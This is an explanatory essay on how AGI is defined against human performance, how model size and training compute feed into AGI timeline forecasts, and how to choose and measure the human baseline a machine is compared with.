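# Does human performance set the bar for AGI, and how large must a model be to clear it?

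## What AGI, model size and a timeline forecast mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do a wide range of mental tasks. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and how well the machine must perform, but most use human performance as the measure. The term began in a small research community and now appears in company charters and commercial contracts. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or might be about to arrive, with its model Astra.

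A timeline forecast is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. Forecasters usually quote a median, which is either the date by which they think AGI is 50% likely to have arrived or the middle answer from a group. Many of these dates are worked out in three steps. The forecaster picks the level of performance that will count as AGI (the bar), works out how large a model or how much computation it would take to reach the bar, and then estimates when somebody will have that much computation available. An error at any step affects the date.

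### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), already involved a bar (replacing people), a size (that of the brain) and a date (within a few decades). Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, was writing about future arms races and wanted a name for machines that could run a factory or plan a battle in place of people. He defined them as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge. The date came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he cited and who had extrapolated that computers would equal brains, for the same cost, within that time. Gubrud did not think the machines had to copy the brain, though, and he expected real systems to take odd forms and skip past human equivalence.

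AI researchers got the term from a different source. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities. Its working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", according to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled thinking that the phrase lacked pizazz but was the best suggestion he had. He learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001.

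They also reprint the definition from the book. It requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. It doesn't mention people or brains, and it sets no level of performance. A forecaster would struggle to derive a model size from it, whereas Gubrud's definition readily suggests one because it names a physical object to compare with.

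### Generality and level of ability

An intelligence's generality is separate from its skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general even though they could barely put a sentence together, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026).

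*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", turned the distinction into a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. The paper placed the ChatGPT of 2023 under "Emerging AGI", meaning general but only equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. It put calculator software in the narrow column at Level 0, despite its skill at arithmetic, because Level 0 is for things that are not AI. The paper also contains an early description of the now familiar uneven profile of chatbots. Those of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the level of a competent adult, but did worse at most other tasks, including mathematics.

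The grid's two columns may be too few. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the grid makes generality a yes-or-no property, and they proposed five degrees of it, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Goertzel would presumably agree that generality comes in degrees, since he holds that no real intelligence is totally general.

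A very simple machine can beat every living person at a narrow enough task, as a calculator does at arithmetic. We therefore can't say how large a model must be to reach human level until we specify how many tasks it must perform at that level.

### Parameters, operations and orders of magnitude

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, which training changes in small steps to improve the output. A model's size usually means its parameter count. Open models are convenient examples because their developers publish this count. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

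It uses only some of its parameters for each token (a word or a piece of one). Most of the network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, each token uses 16 of the 896 experts, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. Adding the parts that every token passes through gives 104 billion active parameters, under 4% of the total. An early article, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, estimated 50 billion, about half the true figure. That estimate equals 16/896 of 2.8 trillion, so it seems to leave out the shared parts.

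A model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs. At four bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. Its active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, determine how much arithmetic it does per token. The two counts can differ widely. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models in which one member has 34.8 billion parameters and uses practically all of them for every token, while another has 37.4 billion and uses 4.7 billion. The largest member has 379 billion parameters but uses 23.6 billion, so it does less arithmetic per token than the 34.8-billion model.

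A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Running compute is the number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s) that a finished model needs in use. A common rule of thumb is two FLOP per active parameter per token, one to multiply and one to add. For Kimi K3, that is about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or roughly 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for a single stream of text at the 62 tokens per second that the early article reported. The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. Running compute also depends on how fast the owner chooses to run the model, so a higher figure doesn't imply a proportionally more intelligent model. Moonshot, for example, sells a version of K3.1 Pro that works two to three times as fast.

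Training compute is all the arithmetic spent on making the model. Here the rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

because learning from a token costs about three times as much as merely processing it. The smallest K2-Horizon model has 0.88 billion active parameters and went through 5.03 trillion tokens in its main training phase, so the sum is 6 × 0.88 × 10⁹ × 5.03 × 10¹², or about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP.

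One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model built for a South Korean government programme, describes a plan to use 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a round number assumed here), the total would be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a hundred times the figure for the small K2-Horizon model, or two orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Estimates in this field are often so rough that only the order of magnitude is worth arguing about.

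Neither size nor training compute determines how capable a model is. K3.1 Pro has the same parameter counts as K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company made it by giving K3 substantially more post-training, the stage after initial training in which a model practises tasks. The score on an in-house coding test rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Better methods help too. Moonshot puts the scaling efficiency of K3's design at about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, K2. If that is right, one FLOP used to train K3 achieves as much as 2.5 used to train K2. Forecasters account for such gains by multiplying training compute by the improvement from better algorithms, and they call the product effective compute.

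### From the bar to a date

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster has settled on a bar and concluded that reaching it takes 100 times the training compute of the largest model so far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If the largest training runs grow at the same pace, a factor of 100 takes 6.6 doublings, or about five years. They may not grow at that pace, since a company can put a bigger or smaller share of its chips into one run. The calculation also ignores better algorithms, which would bring the date forward.

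At this pace, a factor of ten takes about two and a half years, so a forecaster who overestimates the required computation tenfold gets a date only about two and a half years too late. But when estimates of model size differ by four orders of magnitude, the forecast dates spread over about a decade.

"Available" can also mean more than one thing. Somebody may be able to afford the training run years before the finished model is cheap enough to replace many workers. Moravec's extrapolation, which Gubrud relied on, estimated when a computer would match a brain for the same money.

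A forecaster also has to keep the same definition of AGI after making the forecast. Béchard (2025), in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, recounts how chess counted as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then mattered much less. Without a written definition, two people can give dates twenty years apart while expecting the same machines. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* on jasmi.news identifies the basic problem with the usual one-line definitions by asking, "Better than some humans, or all of them?"

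### Why a human bar invites a size estimate

People clear a human bar with a brain that has a finite volume, a finite number of cells and connections, and a modest supply of energy. If a machine can reproduce whatever the brain does that matters for the task, then some finite machine is enough. The same argument doesn't work for a bar like "answers any scientific question correctly", because no known object clears it. With a human bar, the obvious next step is to estimate the machine's size from the brain's, by converting connections into parameters and signals per second into FLOP/s.

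The existence part of this argument is strong, but the counting is much shakier, because it requires converting living tissue into an equivalent quantity of numbers in a computer, and published estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. Morris and colleagues object to Gubrud's definition for a different reason. They argue that resemblance to the brain cannot be a requirement, because transformers, the network design behind current language models, perform well without learning as people do. That seems right, so a forecaster can treat the brain as evidence that a certain amount of machinery suffices, given the right design. A machine could need far less, or far more if its design is less efficient.

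The size estimate also depends on whose brain is the example. Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that scores in the 99th percentile of a human sample in all ten of the mental faculties they list, from memory to social cognition. Probably very few people could do that, and perhaps nobody could. One brain is proof only that one person's abilities can fit in one brain. If the bar combines the best performers in every field, the example is many brains, and the size estimate should be larger. How much larger is unclear, because most of what those brains do is the same.

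### Three different questions about size

People who ask how large a model must be to reach AGI may mean the size of the smallest model that could reach it, the size of the first model that will, or the computation needed to train it. The answers can differ by orders of magnitude.

The brain argument bears on the smallest possible model, as does the opinion of Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person and would have read far less. This is an expectation, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it directly. A small model may fail because of its training, so only successes are informative, each showing that the minimum size is no larger than that of the model that succeeded. The minimum also depends on what counts as the model. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, with their built-in tools,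 so a small network that can look things up might pass where the same network alone would fail.

The size of the first model to clear the bar depends a good deal on money. The A.X K2 team chose an architecture to fit its computing budget, which led to a model with 688 billion total and 33 billion active parameters. That procedure isn't designed to find the smallest model that would do the job. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology in history. Cheaper chips also lower the price, so the fall doesn't directly measure model size, but its steepness suggests that the first model to reach a given level is usually inefficient.

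Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ enormously in size. Suppose the first model to clear some bar has 3 trillion total parameters, 100 billion of them active, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule above, its training takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Two years later, another team clears the same bar with a model that has 30 billion parameters, all of them active, and is trained on 100 trillion tokens. The second model has a hundredth of the total parameters, but its training takes the same amount of compute. These numbers are invented, but developers do train small models on more data per parameter. The smallest K2-Horizon model, which its developers designed for devices with little memory, was trained on more than 5,000 tokens per parameter.

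A forecast of when AGI will first arrive should estimate the cost of training the first such model, which will probably be inefficient. The size of the smallest possible AGI model matters more after that, because it affects how many people can run one and on what hardware.

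## Decide whether human performance should be the bar

There are several arguments that human intelligence is a low or arbitrary point on the scale of what is possible, most of them older than today's language models. They are better than they first sound, but they don't give forecasters a reason to expect that AGI will need only a small model or arrive early.

### The timing argument

The best-known version starts from history. If people began to build a civilisation about as soon as they were able to, they are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have done it. Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The claim also appears in the philosopher's book *Superintelligence*, as Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, reports.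 Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Starting a technological civilisation takes some minimum level of intelligence.
2. Our ancestors' intelligence rose towards that level from below, in small steps.
3. Once they had passed it, civilisation followed quickly by evolutionary standards.
4. Natural selection has had too little time since then to raise intelligence much further.
5. So humans are near the minimum.

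This conclusion concerns the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires. To conclude that machines could far surpass people, we also need the premise, given by the blog Technically Exists (2018), that this minimum is unlikely to be the most intelligence that physics permits. That seems right, since there is no obvious reason for the two levels to coincide, but it is a judgement of probability that the archaeological record can't confirm.

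In a 2015 remark that Brundage quotes, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that AI might run into "a kind of wall" because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. He thought human intelligence may face the same wall, in which case AI might not get far beyond human performance. Such a wall could explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not super-intelligent.

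Chess allows a rough test of this idea. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so searching every line one move deeper takes 35 times the work, and a computer ten million times faster can search only about 4.5 moves further. This is the kind of exponential difficulty Bengio described. Chess programs still beat every living player, partly because they skip most of the lines. So exponential difficulty at a task doesn't mean that people are near the best possible performance at it, although nobody knows how many other tasks are like chess in this way.

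Some writers use the timing argument to set a limit on evolution instead. Sway conjectures in a short forum post that the minimum is also roughly the maximum evolution can produce, because technological progress removes the pressure to get brighter. Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), reaches a similar conclusion about every naturally evolved species in the universe. Despite the title, his conclusion is compatible with Bostrom's claim. If selection for intelligence stops when culture takes over, people stay near the minimum for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. But Miles undermines the premise about small steps. Following the biologist John Maynard Smith, he treats human intelligence as the product of a sudden transition, and a species that crosses the minimum in one jump may land well above it.

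### Farming came late

The premise that civilisation followed quickly is open to doubt. Anatomically modern humans appeared at least 200,000 years ago and farming only about 12,000 years ago, so people who looked like us lived for well over 100,000 years without what we would call a civilisation. Then perhaps ten or more separate populations took up farming within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. They probably didn't all become more intelligent at the same time. A more stable climate, with dependable growing seasons, is a better explanation, so people had probably been clever enough to farm long before.

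The usual reply is that the delay before farming is long only compared with recorded history. The human and chimpanzee lines split about 7 million years ago. If intelligence had risen at a steady rate since then, the 188,000 years before farming would account for less than 3% of the rise, so people would have exceeded the minimum only slightly. The steady rate is an assumption, and a burst of selection late in human evolution would make it false. But climate can't fully explain the delay either, because the last ice age began only about 115,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found no sign of farming in the warm period before it.

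The argument is also weak because we have only one example of a species starting a civilisation. That species' average intelligence may be the wrong measure, since a few unusual people make many of the important inventions and everybody else copies them. People are probably nearer to the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation than to any limit set by physics, but the evidence doesn't support calling them "the stupidest possible".

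### Limits of the brain

The biological argument that human performance is a modest bar doesn't depend on dates. A brain has to fit in a skull, run on food and send its signals through living cells, while a computer has none of these restrictions.

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, reports that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. A brain has time for not much more than a hundred successive steps in any task it finishes in under a second, so it must use many cells in parallel. The excerpt also reports that human working memory holds only four or five items.

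Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second or less, which limits the size of a brain. For any two parts to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the brain can be at most 0.6 metres wide. A sphere of that width holds about 0.11 cubic metres, roughly eighty times the volume of a human brain. The practical limit is smaller, because only thick nerve fibres are that fast. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but makes it only about 40% faster. The brain already uses 20% of the calories that a person burns at rest, though it makes up only 2% of body weight.

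Noise limits how small brain cells can get, even though smaller cells would use less energy and sit closer together. Nerve signals depend on tiny molecular valves that sometimes open at random, and a very thin fibre has too few of them to average out the errors. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that fibres become impossibly noisy at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, and the thinnest fibres in the brain are already close to that.

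A computer's main advantage is speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person even if reproducing each nerve impulse took a thousand transistor operations in sequence. A transistor switches at least a billion times a second, which would allow at least a million impulses a second, compared with a hundred for a neuron. The estimate assumes that somebody knows which operations to run and has enough hardware to run them for every neuron at once.

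When someone claims that a human trait could easily be better, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg propose a useful check, described in *Evolution heuristic*, which is to ask why people have not already evolved that way. For intelligence, there are decent answers. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that extra intelligence can use more energy and slow maturation, and that the ability to learn is less useful to animals that die young. Evolution is also limited to modifying existing parts.

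Natural selection did not favour people for their ability to prove theorems. People have dedicated neural machinery for vision and apparently for language and social life, but they have to do engineering and programming with what Bostrom calls "clunky general-purpose cognition". Their performance at these tasks is therefore unlikely to be close to the best possible. Natural selection had millions of years to improve abilities like recognising a face or walking across a cluttered room, so the human bar is probably much higher for housework than for calculus.

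It's less clear whether brain tissue itself has room for improvement. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, includes the claim that genetic selection might produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. In the Scientific American article, the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth is more doubtful, because the circuits for vision and memory in bees, octopuses, crows and mammals share the same basic arrangement, which suggests a mature design. If Roth is right, engineers can beat the brain by using more energy and space than an animal could, but they may struggle to match it with only as much as the brain uses.

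### Culture and the gap with other apes

Bostrom begins his case for large gains above the human level by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, and only humans have built spacecraft. Fairly small changes to a brain therefore seem to have enormous effects, and much larger changes are possible in a computer.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich instead attributes most of the gap to people copying what others know and improving on it over many generations. Chimpanzees match or beat people on some tests of short-term memory and strategic choice. European explorers without local know-how starved in places where local people lived comfortably. Some isolated groups lost technologies, such as boats, when their numbers fell too low to pass on the skills.

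The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* uses this idea to argue against expecting machines vastly more intelligent than people. If people are only 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates and language accounts for the rest of their success, there may be no second gain as large as the one from language, which a species can acquire only once. In that case, the post predicts "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

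Evidence for the hypothesis is thin. Researchers have studied a few children who grew up without language, but those children had also suffered severe neglect, so nobody can separate the two effects. Musser notes that adults who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, though they had learned both with the help of language.

One commenter on the post makes the good point that if people owe their success to sharing knowledge, machines should have a larger advantage, because they can share it much better. Teaching a student to the level of an outstanding scientist takes many years and usually fails, whereas anyone can copy a program. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one program exchanging everything they have learned every hour. The post's author accepts that machines would have these advantages but still thinks it matters whether they come from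 better thinking or from copying and speed. That distinction matters for controlling such machines but has little bearing on whether they could exceed people.

Henrich's argument affects what a human bar measures. Someone taking a physics exam relies on several centuries of other people's work as well as their own brain. If culture explains most of the difference between a physicist and a chimpanzee, a forecaster can't use the difference in brain size to estimate how much computing capacity physics requires.

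### An arbitrary point or a threshold

Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point." Early AGI researchers saw no reason to think that human intelligence was the highest possible, and they expected machines to surpass it. On this view, a forecaster who uses human performance as the bar is choosing a convenient point on a continuous scale.

The physicist David Deutsch disagrees. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He draws on an analogy with computers. A pocket calculator can do only a fixed set of sums, but a machine with a few basic abilities can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and adding more abilities doesn't let it compute anything new. Deutsch thinks that human minds have crossed a similar threshold, so other minds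 could be faster or have more memory, but they couldn't understand anything that is in principle beyond people.

DYEL's *Ted Chiang's Understand*, a podcast episode that discusses the theory, asks whether the dumbest person you know could make advances in quantum physics. Deutsch's account seems to imply that they could, given enough time and interest.

That may be true in principle, but a bar has to account for time. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do any chess program's calculations. At one minute per position, a million positions would take the person almost two years without sleep, while a fast program gets through them in about a second. The person would therefore lose every game despite being able to compute the same things as the program.

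Deutsch's theory therefore doesn't imply that people are hard to exceed, but accepting it would change how a forecaster interprets progress. If being a universal explainer is a yes-or-no property, as being a universal computer is, then a forecaster might learn very little from steadily rising test scores about how close a machine is to having it. The property is also hard to use as a bar because nobody has a test for it.

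### Are people general at all?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects to the human bar for a different reason. On a podcast as he was leaving Meta, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that the phrase refers to human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. People are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through the possible moves. In his view, people seem general to themselves only because they can't recognise the abilities they lack.

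Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. Hassabis conceded that any real system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. He called a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he considers brains and current AI models to be approximately general in this sense. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

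Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) respond in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant, because people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the memory, time and attention they actually have.

A calculation supports this. An arbitrary rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 30 yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion. According to one estimate in AI Impacts, everything an adult remembers amounts to about a billion bits, so a single such rule would fill a person's memory. But a single rule with 40 inputs would fill the memory of a machine with a thousand times as much. Every finite system covers a tiny fraction of the possible problems, so the argument doesn't show that people are unusually narrow.

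Chess is a stronger example. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player ever, isn't good at chess compared with a program that isn't particularly difficult to write. People care about chess and have tried hard to be good at it, but the best human play is still poor compared with what is possible.

LeCun is right that people are specialised, and Hassabis is right that they can learn to do much that they never evolved to do. Neither point is a strong objection to a human bar, because the bar doesn't require people to be general. A forecaster can ask when a machine will be able to do what people do without deciding what to call it. Both men were still using human ability as a reference point a month later. Fortune (2026) quoted LeCun as saying that training on text alone would never lead to "human-level intelligence", and reported that Hassabis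 expected human-level AGI in five to ten years.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has this if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They propose to measure it by how fast the system learns new skills.

They think a good definition must describe something feasible, be consistent and let people measure progress. They reject human-based definitions of AGI mainly as inconsistent, because these definitions call something general when it isn't. OpenAI's definition, based on "most economically valuable work", also fails the measurement requirement, because a tester would have to keep up with an ever-growing list of tasks.

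One advantage of the proposal is that it includes the speed of learning, while most human-based definitions cover only how well a system performs. But it departs less from those definitions than it seems to, because it still uses people as the standard and requires a system to exceed them at every task rather than match them. Goldfeder and colleagues don't say what counts as useful or set a time limit for learning.

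Suppose one system learns a new accounting procedure in a day and then outperforms 99% of accountants, while another takes a month but outperforms them all. Before anyone could forecast a date for superhuman adaptable intelligence, somebody would have to choose which tasks to test, which people to compare against and how much time to allow. Much the same choices make AGI hard to define.

The paper's other main claim is that specialised systems will beat general ones, so we shouldn't expect the best AI for folding proteins to also be the best at folding laundry. But Goldfeder and colleagues narrow the disagreement by allowing that a single model can specialise internally and by counting designs with separate experts, like Kimi K3's, as doing so.

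### The case for keeping the human bar

People are the only known example of an intelligence that can do such a wide range of things. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, both Morris and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues give this reason for using people as the standard. A human standard also lets a tester give the same task to people and to a machine and compare the results, which nobody can do with a bar like "halfway to the limits of physics".

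The human level also matters economically, even though it is arbitrary, because employers have designed jobs around what people can do. Schools, courts and hospitals are also designed around human abilities, so an AI system that is to work in these settings needs the abilities they require. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks that people get paid for.

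The performance a machine needs to replace a worker can differ from the worker's own, though. Suppose a person charges $40 to check an insurance claim and makes an error 2% of the time, and each error costs the insurer $500. The average cost is 40 + 0.02 × 500, or $50 per claim. A machine that costs $2 per claim breaks even at an error rate of 9.6%, almost five times the person's, because 2 + 0.096 × 500 is also $50. If an error costs $50,000, the person's average cost is $1,040 per claim and the machine breaks even at about 2.1%, close to the person's error rate.

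A more serious problem with the human bar is that AI systems have uneven abilities. Shulman and Bostrom expected this in 2012 because software was already superhuman in many fields. A machine that has just reached the human level at its worst task will be far above it at others. Some people use AGI to mean the point at which machines first become dangerous or first transform science, and that point may come well before a machine reaches the human level at every task.

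Human performance is still the best available bar for forecasts about machines replacing human work in general. Someone interested in one ability, such as designing drugs or breaking into computer networks, would do better to forecast that ability directly.

### Easy to exceed and cheap to reach

When people call human intelligence a modest benchmark, they may mean that much higher levels of intelligence are possible, or that a fairly small model or a modest training run would be enough to match it. The arguments from timing and biology support the first claim but provide almost no evidence for or against the second.

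In chess, the human level was always far below the best possible play. Even so, computers were slow to reach it. In the 1960s, according to The Decoder, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that a computer would be the world's best player within ten years, but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 1997. It is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better than Carlsen.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it could take to reach the human level by rerunning evolution on a computer. They assume about 10²⁵ neurons in all living animals and a simulation that covers a billion years of evolution in one year. Running that much faster than real time is equivalent to simulating 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed. The most detailed neuron models need roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, for a total of 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The paper gives 10³¹ FLOP/s as the low end, although its simplest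 models, at about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, would give 10³⁴.

The world's fastest supercomputer at the time ran at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years. At that rate, even the low figure of 10³¹ FLOP/s was a century away. A year of computing at that speed comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP, 10¹⁴ times the earlier estimate for training the Korean model A.X K2.

Engineers don't have to repeat evolution to build AGI. Evolution didn't select specifically for intelligence, and much of the selection was for things like immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and they know of no good way to narrow that down. At 6.7 years per order of magnitude, the difference between saving 5 and saving 25 is 134 years.

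Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evolution of human intelligence is biased evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. If human-level intelligence arose on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the people on that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. The timing argument leaves the same possibility open, because even the least intelligent species that could start a civilisation may have been extremely unlikely to evolve. After examining the evolutionary record, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it rules out many specific ways in which intelligence might be hard to evolve, and so gives some support to the feasibility of human-level AI. The record doesn't show what resources human-level AI would require.

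Suppose a forecaster estimates that human-level AI will take 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute, then reads Bostrom and lowers the figure to 10²⁶ because humans are a modest benchmark. At the pace of the earlier example, the change moves the forecast about five years earlier, but Bostrom's argument doesn't justify it. His argument is instead a reason to expect less time between AGI and machines far more capable than people, especially if, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds, the range of human ability is narrow.

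## Choose which people the machine is compared with

"Human level" can mean the level of the median adult, a skilled adult, a leading expert, the best person alive or a group of people working together. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a "well-educated adult", while the top level of OpenAI's five-level scale is called "Organizations". The choice hardly matters for an easy task like reading a bus timetable, because most people do it about as well as anyone can. It matters much more for a task like proving theorems, where the median adult scores close to zero and the best person is far above most professionals.

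Which people to compare the machine with depends on what the forecast is for. An insurer that wants to automate claims should compare it with the people it would otherwise hire. Someone forecasting when AI will make major discoveries needs a higher bar, since most people, and even most scientists, never make one. For work that nobody does alone, such as designing an aircraft, the natural comparison is a group. But groups are hard to use as a bar because a group's ability depends on its size and how much time it has.

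### The percentile ladder

Morris and colleagues organize several of these choices into levels. A Level 1 (Emerging) system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. Level 2 (Competent) requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 (Expert) the 90th and Level 4 (Exceptional, originally called Virtuoso) the 99th. A Level 5 (Superhuman) system outperforms everyone. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most tasks, so it can perform well above that level on some of them.

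From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill. To rate a system's written English, for example, a tester would compare it with people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the same level much harder to reach at some tasks than at others. Suppose one adult in ten can program. The median programmer is then at the 95th percentile of all adults, while the median reader is close to the median adult. A system that was Competent at most tasks would perform as well as an average lawyer, programmer and translator, which is more than any one person can manage.

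The levels are also unevenly spaced. If ability follows a bell curve, the 99th percentile (Level 4) is 2.3 standard deviations above the median (Level 2), and the best of a million skilled people is about 4.8 above the median. By that measure, Level 5 is slightly further from Level 4 than Level 4 is from Level 2.

Morris and colleagues say that Level 2 (the 50th percentile) best fits many older definitions of AGI, including Legg's, while Level 4 (the 99th percentile) better fits OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work. Two forecasters can therefore both say "human-level AI" but mean different levels.

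### How to measure the people

To assign a machine a percentile, Burnell and colleagues propose giving a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, and calculating what percentage of them the machine outperforms. The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This group is much easier to beat at specialised tasks than the skilled adults that the Levels of AGI paper uses for comparison, though the two papers share three authors.

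Real baselines are often much rougher. AI Impacts, a research group, needed a beginner's score on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, so its researchers tested themselves and a few friends. In the version of the test they used, a person or program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. The five scores reported in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) range from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%.

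Even if these five people had been a random sample of adults, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance that they were all on the same side of the true median. Their scores could therefore show only that the median was probably between 74% and 89%. AI Impacts counts AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, as the first contest entry to beat its beginners, but AlexNet's score of 84.7% is inside that range.

Effort also makes a large difference. The five people had no time limit and worked for as long as their patience lasted. About ten people from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's lab scored 87% to 88% without trying especially hard, which is higher than AlexNet's score. Karpathy estimated that he could reach about 95% with concentrated effort. Pay presumably matters too, because someone paid a flat fee has little incentive to learn 120 breeds of dog.

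For the top of the human range, AI Impacts used the better annotator of a trained pair, whose error rate was 5.1%, and found that a program beat this in 2015. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues built a more careful human baseline in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. In a year-long experiment, they had trained people label 40,000 images with every category that applied, then measured how accurately five trained people could classify images. Only models from 2020 matched the best of the five. The two studies count correct answers differently, so the better baseline may not explain the whole five-year difference, but it was at least premature to say that the machine beat people in 2015.

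Unequal tools also distort the comparison. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II. Many observers complained that it won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) thinks they were mostly right. DeepMind later limited the program to 22 actions in five seconds and made it move the camera around the map as people do. That version still outperformed 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*. This result would put it at Level 4 of the ladder.

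The software around a model can also change its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of abstract puzzles, at a cost of $26,000, with standard software that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a different set-up, called a Provider Adapter. The $26,000 would pay for 520 hours of a person's time at $50 an hour, so a fair comparison also requires knowing how much time and money the human testers got.

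What counts as equal tools isn't always obvious. Morris and colleagues point out that someone judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough should probably compare it with a person driving a modern car with driver-assistance features, because that is what the self-driving car would replace.

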